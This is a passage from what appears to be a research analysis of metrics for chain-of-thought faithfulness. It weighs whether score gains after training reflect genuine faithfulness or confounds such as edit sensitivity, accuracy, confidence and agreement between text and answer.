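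General sensitivity to edits doesn't explain the rest of the table, however. Training on paraphrasing improved scores on the three sensitivity tests in 26 of 36 comparisons (72 percent), about as often as training on one sensitivity test improved the others (51 of 72, or 71 percent). If models differed only in how strongly they react to edits, training them to react less to rewording should have lowered their scores on the sensitivity tests. The influence runs mostly in one direction, since training on the sensitivity tests improved paraphrasing scores in only 19 of 36 comparisons, about what chance would give.

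A faithful chain of thought should do well on both sensitivity and paraphrasing tests, so paraphrasing is a useful control. If a method raises the sensitivity scores but lowers the paraphrasing score, the model may be reacting more to any change in its chain of thought, which explains the results at least as well as greater faithfulness does.

### Accuracy, confidence and agreement with the answer

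Improved accuracy is not the main reason several scores rose together. Training raised accuracy on OpenBookQA by 6 to 8 percentage points on average, but hardly changed it on LogiQA, where the average gain was less than 0.1 points. Transfer among the corruption tests was still slightly more common on LogiQA.

Confidence is harder to rule out for the corruption tests, because their scores depend on how much probability the original answer loses. If cutting a text short always halves that probability, a model that starts at 0.6 loses 0.3 and one that starts at 0.9 loses 0.45. The second scores better, even though the text matters equally to both. But if rewording the text always removes a tenth of the probability, the more confident model also does worse on paraphrasing, so confidence alone wouldn't explain why training on paraphrasing helps the other tests. It also wouldn't explain the unlearning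 results, because that test counts changed answers, and a more confident model would presumably change its answer less often.

The unlearning score has a different weakness, since any round of training might make a model's answers easier to change with further training, regardless of what the model learned about explaining itself. As controls, researchers could train models on pairs of chains picked at random, to see whether the scores still rise, and could unlearn irrelevant sentences from the trained models, as Mitsuhashi and colleagues did with untrained ones.

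Another candidate is simple agreement between the text and the answer. When Sun and colleagues read the chains of thought that had improved most, they often found that the original text had contradicted the model's answer. In one example, the model had to choose what decaying vegetation helps make possible. The right answer was engines that run on gas, because decaying vegetation forms fossil fuels. Before training, the model wrote that gasoline had no specific connection with decaying vegetation, but still chose the gas engines. After training, it explained the connection. The early-answering score for this example rose from −0.14 to 0.99 and the filler score from −0.12 to 0.99, and the paraphrasing score also improved.

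This is a real improvement, but only in what Parcalabescu and Frank call self-consistency. In another case, the early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92 because the text argued more firmly for the false claim that wet brake pads stop a car fastest. A faithful explanation can defend a wrong answer, so the error doesn't count against the score, but the case shows that the score can rise when a text becomes more one-sided.

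Scores on the unlearning and corruption tests both rose on average, but largely on different questions, so agreement with the answer probably doesn't account for the gains on the unlearning test. For one model, Sun and colleagues listed the 20 chains of thought that improved most on each test. The unlearning list shared only one to three cases with any corruption list, roughly the overlap expected between unrelated lists.
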